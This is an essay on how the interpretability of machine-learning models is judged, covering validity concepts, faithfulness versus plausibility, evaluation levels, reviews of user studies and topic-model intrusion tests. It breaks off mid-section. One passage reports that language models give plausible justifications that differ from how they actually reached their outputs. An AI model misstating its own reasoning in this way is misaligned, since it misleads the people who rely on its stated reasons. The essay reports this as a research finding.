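# The "you'll know it when you see it" problem in evaluating the interpretability of machine learning models

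## What interpretability is and what it means to judge it by eye

In machine learning, interpretability is the ability to explain or present a model in terms a human can understand. People ask for it when a model's good record on past cases is not enough to decide whether to rely on it, as in a hospital or at a parole hearing. There is no agreed way to measure it. Researchers often inspect a model or an explanation, find that it makes sense, and call it interpretable for that reason. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, named this standard "you'll know it when you see it". The difficulty is working out how much such an inspection can establish.

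Suppose a classifier takes a photograph of a bird on a branch and outputs a species. A second program then lays a heat map over the photograph, with red for the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the output and blue for those that mattered least. The red covers the bird and leaves the branch alone. A viewer finds this sensible, because a classifier that responded to branches would be a poor one. What has the viewer learned about the classifier?

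Heat maps of this sort may do very little to help people judge a classifier's predictions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) showed people bird photographs with such maps and asked whether the classifier's prediction was right. It used birds because most people cannot name the species, and it hid the labels, so the 50 participants in each study had only the maps to go by. Participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In a second task, they saw maps for four candidate species side by side and picked the one they thought correct. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right and 26.4% when it had been wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Their confidence in a prediction also had almost no correlation with how well the map highlighted the object.

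This experiment tests whether heat maps help people catch a classifier's mistakes, not whether the maps accurately describe the classifier. A classifier can respond to exactly the bird's pixels and still get the species wrong. An accurate map of that failure would look fine, so viewers can't tell a good classifier from a bad one by whether its map looks fine.

### Models, parameters, activations

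A trained model is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, write a language model as a function $f$ with weights $\theta$, and the same notation fits the bird classifier:

$$y = f_\theta(x)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph as a list of pixel values, $y$ is a list with one score per species, and $\theta$ is the parameters (or weights). During training, a program feeds in a labelled photograph, compares the output with the right answer, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. After training, the parameters stay fixed.

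A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate results are the model's internal activations. The parameters are the same for every photograph, but the activations change. Someone with full access could print every parameter and activation behind a prediction. The printout would be a complete record of the computation, but its numbers wouldn't be labeled with concepts such as "beak", so a reader would learn almost nothing from it. An explanation replaces this record with a sentence, a picture or a smaller model meant to help a person understand how $x$ led to $y$.

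### Readable models and added explanations

Some models are supposed to need no such substitute. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one that predicts whether a person will be arrested again after release. It consists of three if-then rules about age and the number of past crimes, and it is as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in the US justice system that uses more than 130 factors. A judge could apply the three rules by hand. Small decision trees have the same appeal, as do linear models with few features, where the score is a weighted sum such as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b$.

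Whether a linear model, decision tree or rule list is readable depends mostly on its size. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of features fails that standard, as does a very deep tree or an unwieldy rule list. Lipton points out that a compact neural network might be more transparent than any of them, so a model's family doesn't determine whether a person can follow it.

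The alternative is to leave the model as it is and explain it afterwards, which the literature calls post-hoc explanation. The heat map on the bird is an example. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that this is often the only choice for large language models, because nobody knows how to build one that is readable by design.

Rudin thinks this is a poor choice when the stakes are high. An added explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, making the original unnecessary, so every added explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using a different method. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, and anyone who took it for an explanation would wrongly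 believe that the first model uses race. Heat maps show which region of an image mattered, but not what the network did with it. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with one map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and another of the evidence for "transverse flute", and the two look essentially the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), however, caution in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that has to be checked. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Researchers read those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that reading. The caution matters little for a three-rule list, where the text and the computation are the same thing, but it matters a good deal for models that are only partly readable.

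### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem much earlier, with tests of things nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. They say a test has face validity if it appears, on inspection, to measure what it claims to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call checking for this a "sniff test" that is subjective but worth doing first. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) compares the check to a statistical hypothesis test, in that failing it is reason to doubt a measure, but passing it doesn't show that the measure is valid.

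Construct validity, which is harder to establish, means that a measure actually tracks what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of using income to measure socioeconomic status. Income seems right on inspection because it ranks a chief executive above a barista, but it ranks an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low.

Researchers establish construct validity by accumulating evidence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. The investigator then finds that scores correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Because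 a test of ambition would be expected to correlate with those last two, the investigator can fairly safely reject that interpretation.

Predictive validity requires only that a test's score predict something else of interest. Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer may use a block test without caring whether applicants can manipulate blocks, because the score predicts something the employer does care about.

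In the bird example, the map has face validity if the red sits where a sensible person would put it. It has construct validity if the red marks the pixels the species score depends on. It has predictive validity if someone could use it to predict something else, such as which altered photographs the classifier will get wrong.

The same 1955 paper gives an example that is awkward for anyone who thinks a measure must look right to be accepted. A column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness. The thermometer was accepted because its readings agreed with what people felt by touch, different observers got the same numbers, and physical regularities such as melting points became more consistent when it was used. It eventually replaced the sense of touch that people had first used to check it. Jacobs and Wallach call face validity a prerequisite, but the example probably does not count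 against them, because they apply the test to the readings, and the thermometer's readings looked right from the start. Still, an odd-looking instrument can be the better one, and the same might be true of a method of explanation.

*Face Validity Revisited* (1985) presents data suggesting that researchers can reliably measure people's impressions of a test. A researcher could likewise collect a thousand ratings of heat maps and get a stable average, but it would still be an average of impressions. Those impressions also depend on how researchers make the images. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, discusses pictures that researchers generate to show what one unit of an image network responds to. Without added constraints, the procedure often produces noise, so researchers add constraints that push the result towards natural-looking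 images. Some of what makes the picture understandable therefore comes from the constraints rather than the network.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties of model explanations that authors often conflate, though either can occur without the other. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes.

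| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A three-rule list that is itself the model | A fluent written reason for an output that came about in another way |
| **Implausible or unreadable** | A heat map centred on a copyright mark, for a classifier that did rely on the mark | A heat map scattered over random punctuation |

Language models often give explanations that are plausible but false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how they produce confident, reasonable-sounding justifications for predictions they arrived at for entirely different reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst one when a judge takes the stated reason for the real one, because the reason then carries legal weight.

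The copyright mark is a real case. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes an image classifier that recognized horses by a watermark on horse photographs in a well-known dataset, which the organizers and entrants of the dataset's competition had overlooked for years. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, name such models after a horse that audiences around 1900 believed could count. A heatmap that highlights a corner of the image looks broken, so anyone who kept only the sensible-looking maps would have discarded the one that exposed the fault. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a faithful circuit, meaning the set of network parts that carries out some behaviour, can also be too large for anyone to understand.

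An explanation can help people even when it is false, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though no highlight showed what the model relied on.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all, since someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This seems right for the bird classifier but is too strong for a model small enough to recompute by hand. They expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and would rather have researchers ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, than keep using counterexamples to prove that it falls short.

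The two properties call for different scores. Yang and colleagues describe plausibility scores that compare the words an explanation highlights with the words human annotators marked. A common way to score faithfulness leaves human opinion out and deletes text. If $r$ is the set of highlighted words and $p$ the probability the model gives to its original answer $y$, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } r)$$

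$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r \text{ alone})$$

If a highlight is faithful, removing the highlighted words should weaken the model's prediction a lot, and keeping only those words, which tests sufficiency, should weaken it little. Scores on such tests do not always agree. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in which the explanations that did best on a related deletion test could do worst on sufficiency.

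### What a benchmark needs from a measure

A benchmark is a fixed task with a score that researchers use to rank methods, so the score has to mean the same thing for each method. It is hard to say by eye whether a heat map is more sensible than a rule list, or by how much. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people the same task, picking out the correct prediction, both with heat maps and with methods that match parts of a photograph to example patches from the training images.

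Other people must also be able to repeat the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teaching quality one year and 96 the next. Teaching does not change that fast, so the measure was almost certainly faulty.

The method must also be able to fail. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, and they draw on an older criticism that many heat maps help describe a model but offer no testable hypothesis. "The heat is on the bird, which makes sense" has this problem, because if the heat had fallen on the branch, the viewer could have decided that the classifier uses habitat. A falsifiable claim would be that covering the red region lowers the species score more than covering an equal area elsewhere.

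A score can have all of this and still measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a language model benchmark may return the same number every time and miss much of the ability it is named after. Careful practice is uncommon in that field too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 such benchmarks, found that definitions of what was being tested were often missing or contested, and that only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

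Estimates of how often researchers go beyond judging explanations by eye vary widely. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which covers work from 2014 to 2020, found that 33% of papers offered only anecdotal evidence and about 20% included a user study. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that 0.7% tested explanations on people. The two reviews differ so much that they must have counted very different pools of papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11% and claims to have tested faithfulness in 56%, though the second figure counts every such claim, whatever the quality of the test. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a project.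 Of these, 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a difficulty.

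## The 2017 argument and its three levels of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that researchers usually supported claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some used the model in a real application, or a simplified version of one, and reasoned that if it was useful, it must be somehow interpretable. Others chose a class of models they considered interpretable, such as rule lists or linear models with few features, and wrote an algorithm to find a good model within that class. They could then report a number, such as how many features the model used, as a proxy for interpretability.

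Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both practices relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". For the model classes, people at some point looked at rule lists and found them readable, and researchers who count rules in later papers all assume that impression was right. Applications also depend on impressions, though less obviously. Researchers can measure whether a system is useful, but it may be useful simply because its predictions are good, so concluding that it is also interpretable still depends on someone's impression.

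Their phrase echoes a famous line from American law. Ohio courts had convicted a cinema manager, Nico Jacobellis, of obscenity for showing the French film *The Lovers*, and the case reached the Supreme Court. Justice Potter Stewart thought the Constitution allowed obscenity laws to punish only hard-core pornography. In his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), he wrote that he might never succeed in defining it, "but I know it when I see it", and that this film was not it. Chief Justice Earl Warren dissented, asking who could define hard-core pornography any more clearly than obscenity and complaining that the Court kept deciding such cases without giving lower courts principles to follow. Stewart may well have been right about the film, but his answer gave other judges little help in judging other films. He came to regret the line and, according to MTSU's encyclopedia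 entry *Jacobellis v. Ohio (1964)*, bemoaned the prospect of having it as his epitaph.

Doshi-Velez and Kim have a similar complaint. They ask whether the lack of rigour should worry anyone and answer "yes and no". They say "no" because interpretability depends on what humans can understand, which makes humans the right judges and face validity a reasonable first test. But nearly everything passes that test. In a 2019 follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez and Kim, remark that every published form of explanation has face validity, since it would not have got through peer review otherwise.

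The "yes" comes from questions that nobody can settle by looking, such as whether all models in an "interpretable" class are equally interpretable. A decision tree with 5 nodes is clearly easier to follow than one with 5,000, but Lage and colleagues point out that this doesn't tell a designer whether to reduce the number of nodes or the average path length.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how to compare models of different classes. Suppose one model predicts a patient's risk from five features, such as age and blood pressure, and another predicts it by comparing the patient with five past patients (prototypes). Both get a sparsity score of five, but each past patient comes with a whole medical record, so the two scores don't measure the same thing. They ask, too, whether all applications have the same needs. A doctor at a bedside probably wants a different explanation from a biologist who has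 a month to study one.

In *Why Interpretability*, a workshop talk that preceded the paper, Doshi-Velez compared the demand for interpretability to a demand for "good predictions". Good predictions are a sensible goal, but researchers can't test for them until they define "good", for example as being right on average or as rarely missing a sick patient.

### When people need an explanation

Some systems don't need to be interpretable. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention programs that choose advertisements, sort post or keep aircraft from colliding, which all run without a person checking each output. A badly chosen advertisement does little harm. Preventing collisions matters far more, but engineers have studied that problem for so long, and tested their solutions so much in real use, that people trust the system without an explanation.

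Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the problem they gave the machine was incomplete, because they left out part of what they wanted or could not write it down. They distinguish this from uncertainty. A missile's tracked location may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and calculate with it. They can't do this for a missing requirement. Suppose a clinic trains a system to recommend treatments that lower cholesterol, but nobody includes the fact that patients abandon unpleasant treatments. The system could score very well and still recommend treatments that patients won't keep taking. A doctor who saw the reasons for a recommendation might notice that the patient's willingness to follow it was not among them.

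Safety is often incompletely specified in this way, because engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might fail. The same is true of fairness when a lender wants a fair model but can't fully define fairness. When researchers have a precise criterion, as they do for some kinds of fairness and privacy, they can work on it directly without needing interpretability.

If explanations matter most where part of the goal is unwritten, a formula for scoring explanations will probably leave out the unwritten part too. That is a good reason to be wary of scores that involve no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim attach conditions to such scores but don't spell out this difficulty.

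In *When do we need interpretability?*, a blog post responding to the paper, the statistician Roger Peng (2017) doubted that anyone can sort systems in advance into those that need explanations and those that don't. He agreed that interpretability had no real definition and that "we just know it when we see it". But he argued that a lack of interpretability is fine only until something goes wrong, and then somebody urgently needs to know which part of the machine to change. He expected interpretability to follow the same path as reproducibility, which scientists once demanded of some studies and now increasingly expect of all. His point fits the incompleteness account fairly well, since people often find out that they left something out when a system fails in a surprising way.

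### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. The closest, application-grounded evaluation, tests an explanation with its intended users on the real task. If the explanations are meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers have doctors diagnose patients and count the errors. They may use only part of the task to save the doctors' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to measure how much explanations written by other people would have helped, as a baseline. This kind of experiment directly tests whether the system serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive.

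Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task. Members of the public are cheaper and easier to find than doctors, and in an artificial task researchers can control things like time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three experiments, which are easiest to picture with a model that approves or rejects loans:

- In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the one they think is better.
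- In forward simulation, participants see an applicant's details and an explanation, and predict what the model will decide. The right answer is whatever the model decides, even if the model is wrong about the applicant.
- In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the decision, and say what would have to be different about the applicant for a rejection to become an approval.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe forced choice as a "basic face-validity test made quantitative", so it still measures impressions, though more carefully. The simulation tasks are more demanding because they have right answers, and someone can like an explanation but still predict the model's decision incorrectly. Doshi-Velez and Kim count word intrusion, where people look for the word that doesn't belong in a topic, as a kind of forward simulation.

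Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. A researcher scores the explanation with a formal measure, such as the depth of a tree, and a computer can search for the explanation with the best score. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once somebody has validated the model class or the measure in experiments with people. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature, or when experiments on people would be unethical. Validation matters because a researcher whose trees are half the size of a competitor's has shown an improvement in interpretability only if people understand the smaller trees better.

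Some researchers prefer scores that don't involve human participants for reasons other than cost. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, by Meike Nauta and colleagues, collects several of their arguments. The most serious is that people favour simple explanations that match their expectations, so user studies may penalize the methods that reflect the model best. This is a strong objection to forced choice but a weaker one to forward simulation, because participants who rely on an explanation that matches their expectations but not the model will tend to predict the model's outputs incorrectly.

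### Testing a proxy with forward simulation

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did the kind of validation Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for. They tested correctness, also called faithfulness, as a proxy. Researchers routinely score heat maps on it and assume that a higher score means better understanding.

In the experiment, 200 people saw a series of curves. Each curve was a random jagged line with a peak or a valley added at some point, covering 15% of its length. A simulated AI labelled the curve A if the added part was a peak and B if it was a valley. The random line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants needed the heat map over the curve to know where to look. The map showed only the location, so they still had to look at the curve there to work out the label.

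Baer and colleagues then made some of the maps worse by a known amount. One group got maps centred on the right stretch, while the other groups got maps shifted sideways so that they overlapped it by 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without it. Guessing would get half right. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

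| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of labels predicted correctly | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The correctness of the maps affected people's performance, but not across the whole scale. People did clearly worse with 70% maps than with 85% or 100% maps. Their performance did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55% maps, and the data ruled out a drop of ten percentage points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So a researcher who improved a method from 55% to 70% on this proxy could report a large gain even though its users would do barely any better.

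The averages also hide that, with the best maps, some participants scored very high while others stayed near chance. Worse maps mostly reduced the number of high scorers, and with the 70% and 55% maps, nobody got more than 75% right. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with how accurately they predicted the AI only in the group with fully correct maps.

Baer and colleagues used no trained model, so they could set the correctness exactly, but it's unclear how far their results apply to real heat maps. They also note that doing well at forward simulation doesn't guarantee good decisions in practice. Understanding also involves more than prediction, since some participants predicted the AI well but then described the wrong pattern.

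### Which explanation for which task

An experiment like this validates one proxy for one task. To learn which results would carry over to other tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table. Each row would be a real task, each column a method of explanation, and each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. For example, one cell might record how much a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30.

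Here is a small version with invented numbers. Each entry is how many percentage points the share of correct decisions rises when people get the explanation.

| Task | Short decision tree | Similar past cases | Long, detailed rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching a medical error at the bedside | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Removing abusive posts | 8 | 6 | ? |
| Checking a lender for discrimination | 6 | 7 | 11 |
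| Finding patterns in genetic data | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Nobody has tested the detailed rule list on abusive posts. But in the other two columns, the gains for abusive posts are exactly two-thirds of the gains at the bedside, so a reasonable guess for the missing cell is 2. The general version of this trick is matrix factorization, which online shops use to predict what a customer will like. If $M_{ij}$ is the entry for task $i$ and method $j$, the computer looks for a short list of numbers $u_i$ for each task and $v_j$ for each method such that

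$$M_{ij} \approx u_i \cdot v_j$$

Two numbers for each task and two for each method are enough to reproduce the invented table. The bedside task gets $(3, 0)$, the abusive posts task $(2, 0)$ and the genetic data task $(0, 2)$, while the short tree gets $(4, 1)$ and the detailed rule list $(1, 5)$. For the bedside task and the short tree, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives $3 \times 4 + 0 \times 1 = 12$, as in the table. The first number seems to relate to deciding quickly and the second to studying something at length.

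That last step is guesswork because a person has to decide what the computer's numbers mean, which brings back the problem of judging by eye. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect researchers to treat such readings as hypotheses and test them. They also admit that the table would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application. They suggest shared collections of problems, such as patient records or possible cases of lending discrimination, with experts who have agreed to take part.

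Doshi-Velez and Kim guess at what the factors might be. Tasks may differ in how much time and expertise the people involved have, whether those people want to understand one decision or the whole model, and which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly. Methods may differ in the basic units of their explanations, which they call cognitive chunks. A chunk could be a raw feature, a prototype or a concept such as "neurological disorder" that covers many diseases. An explanation can have few chunks or many, define new ones from old ones, combine them in simple or complicated ways, and attach probabilities to them.

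Lage and colleagues tested some of these guesses about methods. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand, like those a machine would learn, and told participants that the rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens. They used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants had to predict a recommendation from the rules, check a recommendation against them, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer. The researchers varied the length of the rules, how often the same terms came up, and the number of new concepts. A new concept was a combination of conditions, such as "coughing and feverish", that the rules could either name or spell out each time.

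New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, and the pattern was similar for foods and medicines and across the three tasks. Lage and colleagues had expected that naming a concept would save people time, but an earlier report on experiments of this kind, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), had found that named concepts consistently slowed people down. This may be partly because each definition adds a line to read, and extra lines slowed people more than anything else. None of the changes had much effect on accuracy. A designer who judged the rules by eye might well have added the names to make them tidier, and users would have taken longer to reach about the same answers.

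The paper's main advice is that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who say their explanations help doctors should test them with doctors, or at least on a closely related task. Researchers who claim only to optimize an accepted measure better can report that measure. This advice rules out a common shortcut, in which researchers justify their work by doctors' and judges' need to understand a model, then report only that their model uses fewer features.

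### The case for looking

Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that looking deserves more respect than the 2017 argument gives it. They think interpretability is a young science that hasn't settled its basic concepts, and that such sciences advance mainly through observation. Scientists had to notice cells, for example, before they could count them. When Robert Hooke drew the cells he saw under a microscope, he didn't need statistics, because the pattern was too intricate to be noise or a flaw in the lens. Olah and Jermyn call this the signal of structure.

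They criticize metrics more harshly than Doshi-Velez and Kim criticize impressions. In their view, a paper that defines a metric and measures it carefully may look rigorous and still be worthless if nobody has checked that the metric tracks the property of interest. They had made this mistake themselves. The summary statistics for a change to one of their methods looked promising, and they realized the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the resulting features by eye.

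The two positions are closer than they sound, since both reject metrics that nobody has validated. Doshi-Velez and Kim mostly want to compare methods, while Olah and Jermyn mostly want to discover what is inside a network, and it is reasonable to rely on looking more for discovery than for comparison. The signal of structure also counts only if the pattern did not come from anywhere else, which is a demanding condition, and Olah and Jermyn concede that some heat maps fail it. A map can look structured because the underlying photograph is, and then it takes an experiment or some other argument to show that the map is informative about the network.

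Offert describes a case in which looking at generated images revealed something that a standard test would probably have missed. Like Stewart's opinion, the case concerns pornography. Yahoo had released a classifier that separates pornographic images from images suitable for the workplace. The researcher Gabriel Goh generated images ranging from those the classifier would score as most pornographic to those it would score as least. The least pornographic ones showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery, which doesn't follow from any definition of pornography. Goh concluded that Yahoo had probably used such scenes as examples of safe images in training.

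This is a discovery about the classifier, or at least a good lead. Yahoo had published the model without its training data, so outsiders couldn't confirm Goh's explanation. Offert also takes the case as a warning that a network's internal states may not correspond to any human concept, even though a picture of a state makes it look as though it does. He recommends showing many pictures of a state instead of a single representative one.

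### What researchers did next

Counts of how many papers test explanations on people probably differ so much because the reviewers searched in different ways. The lowest count is from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, by Ashley Suh and colleagues. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI". Only 253 of these also contained a phrase suggesting that people had taken part in a test. They checked these 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 reported an evaluation with people. That is 54% of the 237 (the paper gives 56% in one place) and 0.7% of the 18,254.

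The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. To be among the 253, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned a "user study" would not have matched on that phrase, although most researchers use it for this kind of experiment. The search would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text.

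The 18,254 figure is also a problem, because not all of those papers claim that people will understand something. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some papers use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which other experts can check directly, but they believe such papers are a small minority. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule, a paper that only improves the accuracy of an already validated class of models doesn't need participants either. The 54% is an imprecise measure of kept promises, since a phrase like "human feedback" in an abstract may refer to how the researchers trained the model.

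Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search was off by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. An error that large is quite possible, because Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the papers they reviewed, and Nauta and colleagues found them in 22%. Both groups looked only at leading conferences, though, where standards may be higher than in the literature as a whole. Even the highest figure leaves nearly four papers in five without a user study, so the complaint still holds despite the problems with the headline number.

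Nauta and colleagues did the most careful review of the literature. They searched twelve major conferences for papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in the title, found 606, and kept the 312 that introduced a method of explanation. Of these, 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, in about 16 papers, used experts in the relevant field. The share of papers relying only on anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies hardly changed.

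A quantitative evaluation can still be a measure of how right an explanation looks to people. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties that a good explanation might have, and 73 of the 312 papers measured exactly one of them. Often that property was coherence, their term for plausibility. The heat map that exposed the horse classifier's reliance on a watermark would score badly on coherence.

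Studies with people can have the same weakness. Suh and colleagues report that many of the 128 evaluations asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, with grammatical errors or gaps in its logic. Many used students in place of the pilots or doctors who were supposed to benefit, some relied on two or three experts, and 13 didn't report how many people took part.

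Moshkovitz and colleagues think the deeper problem is that researchers treat the levels of evaluation as separate activities, for instance by optimizing a faithfulness score without ever checking whether a better score helps anyone do anything. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating each proxy as a hypothesis about a particular task, and relying on it for that task only after an experiment with people supports it. Doshi-Velez and Kim set a similar condition nine years earlier, but this one is stricter because a measure that works for debugging a model would need a new test before anyone used it for medical decisions. People who use explanation methods in their own projects seem to have little faith in the existing metrics. In the paper's survey of 34 such people, only 12 had used any, and the most common check, used by 15, was to compare the explanation with what experts already knew.

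## Topic models: turning a look into a score

The word intrusion test that Doshi-Velez and Kim mention comes from research on topic models. A topic model sorts a collection of texts by subject without being given a list of subjects. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and readers usually see only the most probable words. In a model of *New York Times* articles, one topic included "play, film, movie, theater" and another "sell, sale, store, product". The model also describes each article as a mixture of topics, so an article about cinema ticket sales might be 70% the film topic and 30% the selling topic.

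Social scientists and literary scholars use topic models to find out what a large archive contains, so the topics have to make sense to a reader. For years, the main evidence that topics made sense was a few good-looking word lists in the paper. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) observed in *Reading Tea Leaves* that most papers either showed such examples or simply asserted that the topics were meaningful.

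The numbers in those papers usually measured prediction. Researchers set some articles aside, fitted the model to the rest, and calculated how probable the model found the words in the unseen articles (the held-out likelihood). The probability of a word $w$ in an article $d$ is a sum over the topics $z$:

$$p(w \mid d) = \sum_z p(w \mid z)\, p(z \mid d)$$

If "star" has a probability of 0.02 in the film topic and 0.001 in the selling topic, its probability in the cinema article is $0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.001 = 0.0143$. A model does well if it gives high probabilities to the words that appear, which it can do even with topics that no reader could name.

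### Finding the intruder

Chang and colleagues devised two tests of whether people could make sense of the topics. In word intrusion, a person sees a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, in random order, and picks the word that doesn't belong. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so it doesn't stand out just for being rare. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but can only guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

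The score for a topic $k$ is its model precision, the share of people who find the intruder:

$$\text{MP}_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}(i_{k,s} = \omega_k)$$

Here $S$ is the number of people, $i_{k,s}$ is the word that person $s$ picked, and $\omega_k$ is the real intruder. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If 7 of 8 people find the intruder, the precision is $7/8 = 0.875$. Guessing would give 1/6 on average, or about 0.17, and eight people guessing independently would get at least 7 right about once in 41,000 tries.

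Workers can also agree and still give a topic a very low score. One topic contained "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis", and 7 of 8 workers picked "taxis" as the intruder. But the model had put "taxis" in the topic, so at most one worker could have picked the real intruder, and the precision could be at most 0.125. Someone skimming the list in a paper might have accepted it as a politics topic.

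The other test, topic intrusion, checks whether the model has matched topics to documents sensibly. People see a document's title and opening sentences, along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the topics to which the model assigns the largest shares of the document, and the fourth, the intruder, has a share near zero. People try to pick the intruder. Chang and colleagues scored this with the topic log odds, which penalizes a wrong pick more heavily the larger the share the model assigned to that topic. Suppose the intruder has a share of 0.01 and one person picks a topic with a share of 0.20. That pick contributes $\log(0.01/0.20) \approx -3$, while a correct pick contributes 0. If two of eight people made this mistake and the rest were right, the average would be about $-0.75$. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored close to 0, while the article "Book"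 scored very low, probably because it covers history, science and commerce.

### Better predictions, less readable topics

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) makes no assumption about how topics mix within a document. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats topics as nearly independent, and the correlated topic model (CTM) allows for topics that tend to occur together. The researchers fitted each model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and separately to 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. They removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much general knowledge, and they hired eight online workers for each job of ten questions.

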